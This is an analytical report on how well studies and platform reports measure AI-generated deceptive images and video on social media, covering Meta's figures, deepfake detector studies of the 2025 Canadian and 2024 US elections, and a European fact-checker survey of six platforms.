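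Meta had separate evidence from its investigations of covert influence campaigns. It removed about 20 new campaigns in 2024 and found that generative AI had given them only "incremental" gains in productivity and content. Meta's investigators look for networks of fake accounts and coordinated behaviour, so they can find a campaign without recognising its AI content. They did find some campaigns using AI. In his Senate testimony, Clegg described a Russian campaign that filled fictitious news websites with stories that were probably AI-written summaries of real articles.

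The evidence is weaker for AI-written text and for fakes good enough to pass unnoticed, and it covers only Meta's own services. Dang wrote for Reuters that influence campaigns were moving to other social media and messaging apps with fewer safeguards. Clegg's post mentions fictitious videos about the US election that appeared on X and Telegram instead. AI deception could therefore be more common elsewhere even if the figure for Facebook is low. Meta also makes AI image generators and had an interest in reporting that the danger was small. The figure may still be correct, but that interest is a reason to want the underlying data.

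### Prevalence, removals and refusals

Platforms publish other numbers that may look more useful, the best of which are prevalence estimates based on sampled views, like Pinterest's. Meta reported in March 2026 that violent and graphic content accounted for 0.15% to 0.16% of views on Facebook, down from 0.19% to 0.20%. YouTube has published a similar estimate, the violative view rate, of the share of views that go to videos that break its rules.

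These estimates depend on how reviewers apply the rules. In the same report, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

A prevalence estimate also counts only content that breaks a rule, and much AI deception breaks no rule. Meta decided that the Haifa video did not violate its misinformation policy, because the video did not contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. Čejková found in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* that no version of the policy since 2023 has defined misinformation. To measure deception, reviewers would have to judge whether sampled posts were misleading, as fact-checkers have done independently in a European survey of six platforms.

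Removal counts are much larger but much less informative. Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. Like the number of records in an incident database, this total can rise because detection improves. Suppose criminals submit 100,000 scam advertisements a year. If Meta's software improves from catching 40% of them to catching 80%, removals double from 40,000 to 80,000, while the number left on the platform falls from 60,000 to 20,000. Someone who saw only the removals would think the problem had doubled, when users' exposure had probably fallen. Meta also says it removed 92% of the advertisements before anyone reported them. This is a share of the advertisements it removed, so it excludes any that neither Meta nor its users noticed.

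European figures show how easily such counts mislead. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta removed over 4.4 million advertisements in EU countries in the first half of 2024, over 170,000 of them under its misinformation policy. For the second half of 2025, Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) lists over 11 million removals, over 250,000 of them for health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour or interference with voting or a census. The narrower count rose by almost half, while its share of all removals fell from about 4% to about 2%. Neither change is good evidence about deception, because the two reports cover different policies and slightly different groups of countries. The later report also contains an evident mistake, listing over 2,700 removals under those policies in Estonia but only "over 700" there in total.

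None of these counts separates AI-generated content from the rest. Clegg told reporters that Meta tries to make its enforcement "agnostic about the origin of the content". This approach makes sense for catching fraud, but it gives the company little reason to record which cases involved AI.

Refused requests do concern AI directly. In the month before the 2024 US election, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden. The refusals are evidence that people wanted such pictures and that the filter worked, but they don't measure attempted deception, because one person may have tried many times and others may have wanted a picture for a joke or a birthday card. Meta did not publish the number of requests that got past the filter. Its count would also exclude any pictures people made with another company's generator.

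### After January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States. *Meta officially ends its US fact-checking program* (Silberling, 2025) reported that the last American fact-checkers would stop work on 7 April. The decision affected ten partners, according to iMEdD Lab. Meta had similar arrangements in about 119 countries.

Meta replaced the American fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes, which publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other agree on it. Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the old programme. But these are mostly different posts. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* (2026) looked at Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. A researcher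 could calculate how many posts with notes contain AI content, but the result would not be comparable with the 2024 figure.

Meta can therefore no longer produce the figure for the United States, though it still could elsewhere, at least for now. Fact-checkers continue to work with Meta in the European Union, and in August 2026 it agreed under EU pressure to fact-check claims about the border of Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*). In September it began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Fact-checking continues there during the test, but Meta was suggesting it could end, according to Bell (2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). The Oversight Board asked Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes (Geo News, 2026, *Oversight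 Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*). Even where the ratings continue, Meta would have to recalculate the 2024 figure without the American ratings to make a fair comparison.

Meta's plan for the 2026 US midterms describes labels, disclosure rules and Community Notes but gives no figure for AI deception. Meta (2026) added in June that a new tool would tell users more about advertisements it detects as made with other companies' AI. The highlights of Meta's March integrity report also give no estimate of how common AI deception is. They describe individual influence campaigns, such as a Pakistani network that used AI to choose targets and generate realistic video. In the same highlights, Meta reports removing more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, between November 2025 and January 2026.

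Even a count of Meta's AI labels would be incomplete. The Oversight Board found that Meta could automatically label only still images, using information that many AI tools embed in the file but users can easily remove. For video and sound, Meta relies mainly on users to disclose that they used AI. The Board observed that the page behind the Haifa video, which was already posing as a news source, would not have disclosed this.

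## The 2025 Canadian election: running a detector over collected posts

Researchers outside a platform can collect public posts and run a detector over every image, so the result does not depend on what users report or fact-checkers review. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues did this for the federal election of 28 April 2025 in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025). They gathered 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April. On X they streamed posts containing keywords such as "carney", "poilievre" and "#cdnpoli", leaving out retweets and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. They ran similar searches on Bluesky and in selected Reddit forums.

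The detector flagged 5.86% of the images as AI-generated. The rate was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. The overall figure is closest to the rate on X because about 65% of the posts came from X. A simple average of the three rates would be 4.5%.

The paper calls any AI-generated image a "deepfake", including art and obvious jokes, so 5.86% is an estimate for all AI-generated images, not only deceptive ones. The estimate also excludes videos and posts that didn't match the searches. The follower limit removed spam but may also have removed some heavy users of AI images. In Ricker and colleagues' study of Twitter profile pictures, which Indicator summarises, accounts with AI-generated faces were far newer than others and mainly sent spam.

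### Correcting for the detector's errors

The flagged share includes false positives and leaves out the AI images that the detector missed:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for a similar problem, in which one AI model grades the output of another.

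Livernoche and colleagues tested their detector on 1,220 hand-labelled images from the same election posts and found a sensitivity of 77.9% and a specificity of 99.2%. For X, the share corrected for these error rates is therefore (0.079 + 0.992 − 1) ÷ (0.779 + 0.992 − 1), or 0.071 ÷ 0.771, which is about 9.2%. This correction is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's published figures.

| Platform | Posts | Flagged share | Corrected share | False positives as a share of flags | Approximate 95% range for the corrected share |
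|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 121,168 | 7.9% | 9.2% | 9% | 8% to 10% |
| Reddit | 1,440 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 23% | 2% to 4% |
| Bluesky | 65,170 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 36% | 1% to 2.5% |
| All | 187,778 | 5.86% | 6.6% | 13% | 5.5% to 7.5% |

The correction raises the figure for X and lowers the one for Bluesky. On X, the detector missed more AI images than it wrongly flagged genuine ones. On Bluesky, AI images were so rare that false positives outnumbered the misses. The two errors cancel when

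true share = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)] = 0.008 ÷ 0.229,

or about 3.5%. Below that level this detector overstates how common AI images are. The paper describes its estimates as conservative because the detector misses some AI images. That is correct for X and for the total, but not for Bluesky.

### How much 1,220 test images can show

The published rates imply that the detector wrongly flagged 8 of the 1,057 real images and missed 36 of the 163 fakes. With so few errors, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the sensitivity from 71% to 84%. False positives could therefore make up anywhere from an eighth to two-thirds of the flags on Bluesky. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the same uncertainty by redrawing both error rates 10,000 times and recalculating the estimate each time. It also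 warns that the correction assumes constant error rates across all the data.

That assumption is doubtful here because of how the team chose its test images. *OpenFake* (Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper on the data behind the detector, describes how the team examined more than 2,000 randomly chosen images from a 72-hour period. They kept real images only if they could find evidence of authenticity, such as a credit from a reputable source or other photographs of the same event. They also removed screenshots of text and drawings. They acknowledge that this selection may have discarded some of the hardest fakes. If so, the true sensitivity is lower than 77.9% and the corrected shares are too low.

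Removing screenshots and drawings could have the opposite effect. The detector still had to classify such images in the full collection, and nobody measured how often it misclassified them. The election paper notes that many of the "non-political deepfakes" were simple logo edits or overlays, which suggests that the detector did flag graphics of this kind. If its specificity were 97.8% instead of 99.2%, false positives alone would account for every flag on Bluesky. Reviewers could have tested this by checking a few hundred randomly chosen flagged images, a simple form of two-stage sampling.

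The hand-labelled images provide a rough check on the total. The team identified 163 fakes among just over 2,000 random images, or about 8%, which is close to the corrected 6.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the mix of platforms may differ between the two collections.

The *OpenFake* paper also shows how much a result can depend on the detector. It compares three versions of the same type of model, each trained on a different dataset and tested on the same 1,220 images. From their error rates, one can calculate what share of posts each version would flag if 6.6% contained AI images.

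| Training data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share it would flag if the true share were 6.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFake | 86.5% | 97.6% | 8% |
| GenImage | 4.3% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Semi-Truths | 90.8% | 22.0% | 79% |

A study that reported only the flagged share could therefore have published anything from 0.5% to 79% for the same posts.

A detector's high specificity on one collection of images may not carry over to another. In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a different detector on OpenFake images. Versions trained on 30,000 and 100,000 images accepted at least 99.5% of the real images in OpenFake's test as real. A version trained on 50,000 accepted only 29.7% of a set of recent smartphone and stock photographs. The researchers attribute such failures to older training photographs, which look unlike those from modern cameras. The Canadian team was right to test its detector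 on images from the posts it was studying.

### How many people saw the images

Flagged posts drew 0.52% of all views on X, and those classed as politically harmful in the paper drew 0.12%. Since 7.9% of the posts were flagged, the average flagged post received about a fifteenth as many views as the average post.

The detector's error rates are too high to measure such small view shares precisely. With a false-positive rate of 0.8%, about 0.73% of all the X posts would be genuine images that the detector wrongly flagged. If those posts drew an average number of views, they would account for 0.73% of views, which is more than the total for all flagged posts. Either the wrongly flagged posts drew fewer views than average or the detector made fewer mistakes on popular images. Applying the correction formula to the view share gives a negative number, so correcting that share requires error rates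 measured on images sampled in proportion to their views.

The conclusion that AI images had a modest reach is probably still right. Images that the detector missed would make up about 2% of the posts on X. If they got as many views as the average post, AI images would have accounted for roughly 2.5% of views in total. A few missed images with very large audiences could raise that share.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* found the opposite pattern, with AI images overrepresented among viral posts. But it examined only posts that had received a Community Note, and contributors are unlikely to write notes on posts that hardly anyone has seen. The Canadian collection included many of these little-seen posts. In that collection, realistic fabricated images drew more views than most other political categories, so the average for all AI images is a poor guide to how many views the most deceptive ones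 received.

### Using a model to infer intent

To find out what the flagged images were for, the researchers used Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. They gave it each flagged image with the text of the post and asked for a brief explanation and one of seven categories:

- defamatory: mocks or attacks a person or group
- conspiratorial: suggests hidden control or corruption
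- propaganda: promotes a leader, party or ideology
- fabricated: imitates a realistic or news image
- hate: targets an identity group
- benign: symbolic or satirical political content
- non-political: art or other content unrelated to politics

The model can estimate the message that a post appears to convey, but it cannot determine the poster's motives. The published version of the paper makes this distinction and calls the result "perceived communicative intent", while the first version called it simply intent. The researchers do not report checking the categories against human judgements. The model also had to assign a category to every flagged image, including genuine photographs flagged by mistake.

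According to the paper, most detected deepfakes were benign or non-political, but by its own figures those two categories together made up only 49.4%. The other five categories make up about 3% of all collected posts, before any correction for errors. This share still doesn't measure deception, because a crude caricature can be defamatory without fooling anyone. Of the seven categories, "fabricated" is the closest to deceptive content.

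A second model, Llama 3.3, estimated each author's political leaning from their five most recent posts. The researchers checked the results for 200 authors and judged them accurate, though more than a third of the posts came from accounts the model labelled "unknown". The detector flagged 9.24% of images from right-leaning accounts and 3.87% from left-leaning ones. Livernoche and colleagues gave 8.66% and 4.42% in an earlier abstract. Those figures did not match the paper's table, and they corrected them in the published version.

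Part of this gap comes from where people post. About 94% of the right-leaning posts were on X, compared with 42% of the left-leaning ones, and AI images were far more common on X than on Bluesky. Within X, the gap was smaller than in the overall figures, with the detector flagging 9.7% of right-leaning images and 6.45% of left-leaning ones. On Bluesky, it flagged 1.71% and 1.95%, a difference too small to mean much with only 53 flagged posts from right-leaning accounts.

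### The 2024 US election on X

A similar study of the American presidential campaign produced a higher figure. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, collected about 2.5 million images from election-related posts between July and September 2024. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each image was AI-generated. It gave a usable answer for about 90.5% of the images and classified 12.33% as AI-generated.

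This does not show that AI images were more common in the American campaign than in the Canadian one. The researchers tested GPT-4o on 1,200 AI images, taken from DALL-E and Midjourney galleries and a set of synthetic profile pictures, and on 1,200 ordinary images from the web. None of these images came from the election posts. The researchers report an F1 score of 0.96, which combines missed AI images and false positives, but they don't report either error rate separately.

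A prevalence estimate needs both the detector's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, because different combinations of the two fit the same F1 score. If every error in that test had been a missed AI image, the sensitivity would have been about 92% and the corrected share of AI images about 13%. If every error had been a false positive, the false-positive rate would have been about 8% and the corrected share about 4%.

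The actual uncertainty is larger, because posts on X are harder to classify than gallery images. In a test on posts with Community Notes, *The Synthetic Media Shift* found that the newer GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 15% of real images. At that rate, false positives alone would exceed the 12.33% that Chen and colleagues reported. GPT-4o may have made fewer of these errors, but Chen and colleagues did not measure them on election posts.

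Chen and colleagues also found that 10% of the users who shared AI images posted 80% of those images, so a sample that misses a few prolific accounts could give a noticeably different result. In the Canadian study, the accounts that posted the most AI images generally had small followings, which helps explain how such images could be fairly common among posts but rare among views.

About 23% of the American users who shared any image shared at least one that GPT-4o classified as AI-generated. False positives inflate this figure more than they inflate the share of images flagged. With a false-positive rate of 5%, someone who posted 20 genuine photographs would have a 64% chance of having at least one flagged.

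### Image detectors outside the laboratory

Most detectors do worse on circulating images than the Canadian one did in its own test. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The researchers used news reports, fact-checks and creators' disclosures to establish which images were fake, and did not use a detector to select them.

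| Type of model | Average sensitivity | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Six specialist models that also process language | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models | 51.9% | 5.6% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash performed best overall, detecting 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the real ones. Of the AI images, 37% were each missed by at least three-quarters of the 24 models, so combining several models would not catch all of them. Small edits were especially hard to detect. For 17 of 20 edited photographs, most models accepted both the original and the altered version as real. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a picture, which someone then submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard.

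All ten visual detectors did worse on this collection than their average on eight older test sets. The collection may itself be unrepresentative, because it contains only fakes that someone exposed and documented. It also includes edits, whereas the Canadian detector's training emphasised fully generated images.

The correction formula is also unreliable for weak detectors, because the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). In Yu and colleagues' test, a visual detector called PGC flagged 15.5% of the AI images and 14.6% of the photographs, so the denominator is about 0.009. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by more than 100 points, compared with 1.3 points for the Canadian detector.

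General-purpose models partly rely on what surrounds an image. When Yu and colleagues cropped captions, watermarks and other surrounding material from 126 posts, these models' average sensitivity fell by 12.8 points, while the visual detectors' rose by 5. A study should therefore measure error rates on the same kind of input it plans to analyse, whether bare images or screenshots of whole posts.

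Detectors also become outdated as image generators improve. *The Synthetic Media Shift* tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. One detector, RINE, identified 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but 39% of those from late 2025. Another, B-Free, fell from 71% to 42%. False-positive rates changed little, and averaged between 15% and 31% depending on the detector.

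This decline can hide a real increase in AI-generated images. If 10% of images were AI-generated in both years and RINE wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, the flagged share would fall from about 34% to 31% only because the fakes had become harder to detect. To measure a trend, researchers need to retest their detector on new images in each period.

Commercial tools can be considerably better. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and authentic media, mostly American. Reality Defender classified 93.5% of the images correctly, and Illuminarty 49.4%. Most of the items were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have classified 86% of the images correctly, and only four of the nine commercial tools did better. Such a program would be useless for estimating prevalence, so accuracy on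 a mostly fake collection can be misleading.

### Video is harder

The same program would have labeled 82% of Lin and colleagues' videos correctly, and none of the three commercial tools they tried on video matched it. The best, Incode, scored 77.3%, and it rejected some clips because it needs a large enough face.

Repeated sharing makes the problem worse, because platforms compress a video each time someone uploads it, which erases the faint traces that many detectors rely on. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, simulated this by compressing each of 10,000 clips between 1 and 20 times, with settings modelled on apps such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X. The clips included genuine footage with camera faults that resemble signs of AI generation. When they set each of 18 detectors to wrongly flag only 1% of the real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

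At that setting, the best detector, WaveRep, flagged 14.1% of the fake videos. If 2% of the videos in a collection were fake, it would correctly flag about 0.28% of the collection and wrongly flag 0.98%, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be false. The tests simulated sharing and used openly available detectors, so a commercial tool might do better on real posts. The results are still a strong reason not to repeat the Canadian method on video with one of these detectors.

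Human reviewers could not reliably label the clips by watching them. Liu and colleagues asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 of them. They recognised 44.5% of the fakes and 66.9% of the real clips, and the specialists did no better than the students. To label a test set reliably, researchers would need other evidence, such as the original footage or an admission by the video's maker.

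## A European survey of six platforms: fact-checkers review a random sample of what people saw

The Canadian team first used software to find AI images, then used a model to identify their purpose. In SIMODS, a European project led by the non-profit fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, professional fact-checkers first decided whether posts were false or misleading, then checked the misleading ones for AI-generated pictures or video. The project covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The first wave ran in March and April 2025. The second covered October 2025 and was the first to measure AI content. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* presented the results in March 2026.

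### From keywords to ratings

The fact-checkers began with about 100 search terms in each language on five subjects: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the terms were neutral, such as "Zelensky" and "migrants". The rest were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The team collected about 3.3 million posts, which had about 18 billion views.

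The team took up to 20,000 random posts per platform and language. Many had nothing to do with public affairs, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove posts about sport, celebrity gossip and news from other parts of the world. They gave the model the text of each post or, for TikTok and YouTube, a transcript of the video.

From the remaining posts, the team drew 500 per platform and country, 12,000 in all, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be in the sample as one with 10,000. This is a form of exposure weighting, so the share of sampled posts that are misleading is, without further weighting, an estimate of the share of views that went to misleading posts. The sampled TikTok videos averaged about 300,000 views, compared with about 23,000 for all the TikTok videos collected.

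One fact-checker in each country rated every post. "Misinformation" meant a verifiably false or misleading claim that could cause public harm. Other posts were "credible", "unverifiable" (mostly opinion), "abusive" or "borderline", which meant that they fed a misleading narrative without stating a clear falsehood. The project then calculated

prevalence = misinformation ÷ (misinformation + credible + unverifiable).

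A second fact-checker independently rated a fifth of the posts. The two agreed 85% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Many of their disagreements were over whether a post was credible or unverifiable, which doesn't affect the result because both categories are in the denominator.

The team estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It redrew the sample 1,000 times from the rated posts, so some posts appeared more than once and others not at all. Each time, it also randomly changed some of the first fact-checker's labels, at the same rate as discussion had changed them in the double-checked posts. In Slovakia, for example, discussion had changed 12 of 68 "abusive" labels. The interval covers the middle 95% of the 1,000 results.

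### What each platform supplied

The team asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language under a European law that gives researchers access to public data. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave the team access to their research interfaces, which return posts that match a search but cannot produce a random sample. X refused in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the legal requirements, so the team used a commercial tool to collect posts from X's search results. For Facebook and Instagram, the team used the Meta Content Library, which allowed downloads only from larger accounts, such as Facebook pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers.

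The six samples therefore differ somewhat. A misleading video from a small Facebook page could not be counted, while one from a small TikTok account could. LinkedIn's sample also seems to have been collected without the keyword search, since it contains 1.28 million of the at most 1.6 million posts the company had offered. LinkedIn is a professional network and may well carry little misinformation, but its figure could also be low partly because some of the terms the team used to search the other platforms were typical of false claims.

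### How much of the misinformation used AI

Science Feedback published the prevalence of misinformation among assessed posts (those rated as misinformation, credible or unverifiable) and the share of that misinformation that was AI-generated. Multiplying the two gives the share of assessed posts that were AI-generated misinformation.

| Platform | Misinformation (95% interval) | Share of misinformation with AI images or video | AI-generated misinformation as a share of assessed posts |
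|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) | 24% | 6% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) | 7% | 1% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) | none found | none found |

Facebook had more misinformation than YouTube but less than half as much misinformation that used AI. The figure for X is close to the 5% that Drolsbach and Pröllochs found among misleading posts with Community Notes. Facebook's 7% is well above the "less than 1%" that Meta reported for 2024, though the years, topics and methods of choosing posts differ.

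Health was the subject of 57% of the AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. In one YouTube video, an AI-generated character called "Dr. Isabela Navarro", in a white coat with diplomas behind her, claimed that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views. The channel posted only videos of her and earned advertising money.

The project has measured AI content only once, so its data cannot show a trend, although Science Feedback writes that the AI figures "indicate rapid growth". Rapid growth over several years is still very likely, because convincing AI video barely existed before.

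### What the labelling figures imply

According to Science Feedback, only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label. The report gives rates of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero for the other platforms. These cannot be the percentages of each platform's own AI-generated misinformation that were labelled, because the overall rate could then be no higher than 14%.

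The platform figures add up to the overall one, apart from rounding, so they are probably shares of all the AI-generated misinformation in the study. The smallest counts that fit these figures are 109 AI posts, 18 of them labelled (15 on TikTok, 2 on Facebook and 1 on YouTube). Science Feedback's short summary, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, lists the platform figures in brackets after the total, which fits this reading.

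If so, the labelling rate on TikTok was higher than 14%. For example, if 60 of the 109 posts were on TikTok, 15 labels would be a rate of 25%. Most AI-generated misinformation still had no label.

A total of 109 would also mean that the AI shares are based on few cases. With 60 AI posts on TikTok, the table gives a share of 6%, but random error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 7.5%. Instagram's 2.6% is probably based on two or three posts.

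### Why 6% is not a share of all viewing

The 6% for TikTok is a share of views of posts about five contentious subjects. The sample excluded most of what people watch on TikTok, such as music, comedy and sport. If posts on the five subjects made up a tenth of all viewing (an invented figure), AI-generated misinformation about them would account for 0.6% of viewing. AI deception on other subjects, such as a fake celebrity romance, would add to that.

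The formula also leaves out borderline and abusive posts, which were common on TikTok. Science Feedback reports that misinformation, borderline and abusive posts together made up 43.2% of the posts in the five main categories. This implies that misinformation alone was about 19% of those posts, and AI-generated misinformation about 4.5%.

Counting every post the fact-checkers reviewed, including irrelevant ones that the language model had failed to remove, lowers the misinformation rate further. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reports that misinformation on TikTok in the first wave was 20.1% by the project's formula but 11.2% of all posts reviewed.

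Science Feedback has a reasonable case for using only posts on these topics as the denominator. Experts who advised on the European indicators recommended comparing misinformation with other content on similar topics, and a figure that includes dance videos is of little use to someone who wants to know how reliable TikTok is on vaccines. But the headline claim that a quarter of TikTok posts are misleading is true only of posts on these topics.

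### How much depends on the keywords

The published intervals account for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of search terms. Amarasinghe and colleagues used data from the first wave to test how much that choice affects the results. Most of them work at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, a partner in the project. They redrew the keyword list 500 times from the original terms, so that some terms counted twice or more and others dropped out. For each new list, they redrew the posts 500 times and recalculated the prevalence.

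| First wave | Estimate | Interval from sample size alone | Interval that also allows for keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.1% | 17.9–22.6% | 12.6–25.5% |
| X | 8.7% | 7.3–10.4% | 5.9–14.0% |
| YouTube | 6.8% | 5.4–8.4% | 4.4–9.5% |

TikTok's interval became almost three times as wide, growing from 37.5–48.9% to 23.0–52.9% for posts in French. The intervals for Facebook and Instagram hardly changed, but only because the researchers had no record of which keyword found which post on those platforms. The keywords may matter just as much there.

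Amarasinghe and colleagues could measure only how much the results vary when the search terms are redrawn from the same list. If the whole list is biased towards misinformation, every redrawn list will be too. There is reason to think it is, because the fact-checkers tested the ambiguous and misinformation-related terms and dropped any that did not turn up a viral misleading post in the first 20 results. Half of the list therefore consists of terms that the fact-checkers knew would find misinformation. Weighting posts by views reduces this bias, because an obscure post is unlikely to enter the sample whichever term finds it, but the weighting cannot add popular posts that none of the terms matched.

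Between the two waves, the measured share of misinformation rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, a change Science Feedback treats as significant for YouTube. Both waves used the same search framework, so errors from the keywords should partly cancel out. However, these are the only two platforms whose research interfaces the team used in the second wave, and the new source of posts may explain some of the rise.

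### Judging AI and falsehood by eye

The fact-checkers judged by eye whether a misleading post contained AI-generated images or video. Science Feedback does not report how often they were wrong. People in general are poor at recognizing AI-generated images and video, but fact-checkers can also investigate an account and its other posts.

The fact-checkers classed only 2.6% of the misleading posts on Instagram as AI-generated, so they can't have mistaken real pictures for AI very often there. If they were about as careful with video, such mistakes account for little of TikTok's 24%. They more likely missed some AI content, so the true shares are probably higher.

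The survey's count of AI content leaves out AI-written text, because the fact-checkers had no reliable way to recognise it. Text posts are still included in the total, which lowers the measured AI share on platforms where people write more. This may explain some of the gap between X and the two video platforms.

Fact-checkers can also misjudge whether a post is true. When Amarasinghe and colleagues used the double-checked posts to correct the first fact-checkers' ratings, the estimate for YouTube in the first wave rose from 6.8% to 8.3%, and the one for French-language Facebook from 16.0% to 21.3%. The estimates rose because the first fact-checkers had missed misinformation more often than they had wrongly flagged other posts.

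Even a perfectly accurate rating would not show whether someone meant to deceive. The project counts false and misleading claims whether or not the person posting them believes them, since it is rarely possible to tell from a single post. Someone who sincerely thinks that lemon juice detoxifies the body and illustrates the claim with an AI picture is counted together with the makers of "Dr. Navarro", even though the lemon juice picture itself may not have misled anyone.

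Conversely, an invented AI doctor who gives correct advice deceives viewers about who is speaking, but a fact-checker who judges only the claim would rate the video credible. The study cannot count such cases because the fact-checkers looked for AI only in posts they had already rated as misinformation. It also cannot show whether AI-generated posts are more likely to be misleading than others, because that would require knowing how many credible posts used AI.

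### Finding something and being shown it

Other researchers have counted how many of the top results of a search are misleading or AI-generated. This measures findability, or what people get when they look for a subject. Exposure is what people see, including everything a platform recommends to them without a search.

Findability and exposure can differ greatly. Suppose a search for "vaccine dangers" returns 20 videos, 12 of them misleading, so findability is 60%. If few people make that search, the misleading videos may receive only 20,000 of the million views that go to vaccine videos, an exposure of 2%. A platform could also hide misleading videos from search results but recommend them heavily, which would make exposure higher than findability.

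TrustLab, a company that monitors online content, measured how easy it was to find disinformation on platforms that had signed a European code against it, which it called "discoverability". Its pilot, *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (Code of Practice on Disinformation, 2023), took keywords from claims that fact-checkers had found false. Analysts with new accounts searched for these keywords and kept at most five posts per search. Among the posts they found, the misleading share was 42.8% on Twitter, 31.3% on Facebook and 8.2% on YouTube. TrustLab said the posts were not a random sample of what was on the platforms.

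A larger second study, the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), found rates of 22% overall, 44% on Facebook and 9% on YouTube. The platforms paid for the study, though TrustLab says it chose the method and analysed the results without them.

TrustLab's second study ranked countries and platforms differently from SIMODS. Spain had the highest rate of the four countries in TrustLab's study and the lowest in the first wave of SIMODS. YouTube ranked last in TrustLab's study, below LinkedIn, but ranked well above LinkedIn in both waves of SIMODS. The studies took place about a year apart and used different keywords, which may also have contributed to the differences. Even so, a ranking by findability is a poor substitute for one by exposure.

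TrustLab's second study also put only 61 of 3,985 misleading posts, or 1.5%, in the category "manipulated or synthetic media". The counts for the eight categories add up to exactly 3,985, so each post evidently went into just one, and an AI-generated video about vaccines could have been counted as medical misinformation. Comparing the 1.5% with the 24% for TikTok therefore doesn't show that AI content rose sharply.

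*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, looked for AI content directly. The researchers examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. They chose search results because a feed depends heavily on what its user has watched before. Two people judged each post without seeing its caption or any AI label.

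About 25% of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery. For Instagram, the paper's text gives 4.9%, but its table lists 19 of 690 results, which is 2.8%. Many videos came up in several searches, so the 344 AI results on TikTok across two rounds of collection came from only 140 different videos. The choice of hashtag also affected the results. In the second round, 38% of the TikTok results for hashtags about the Pope contained AI imagery in Poland, compared with 6% in Spain, where #papa also brought up videos about fatherhood.

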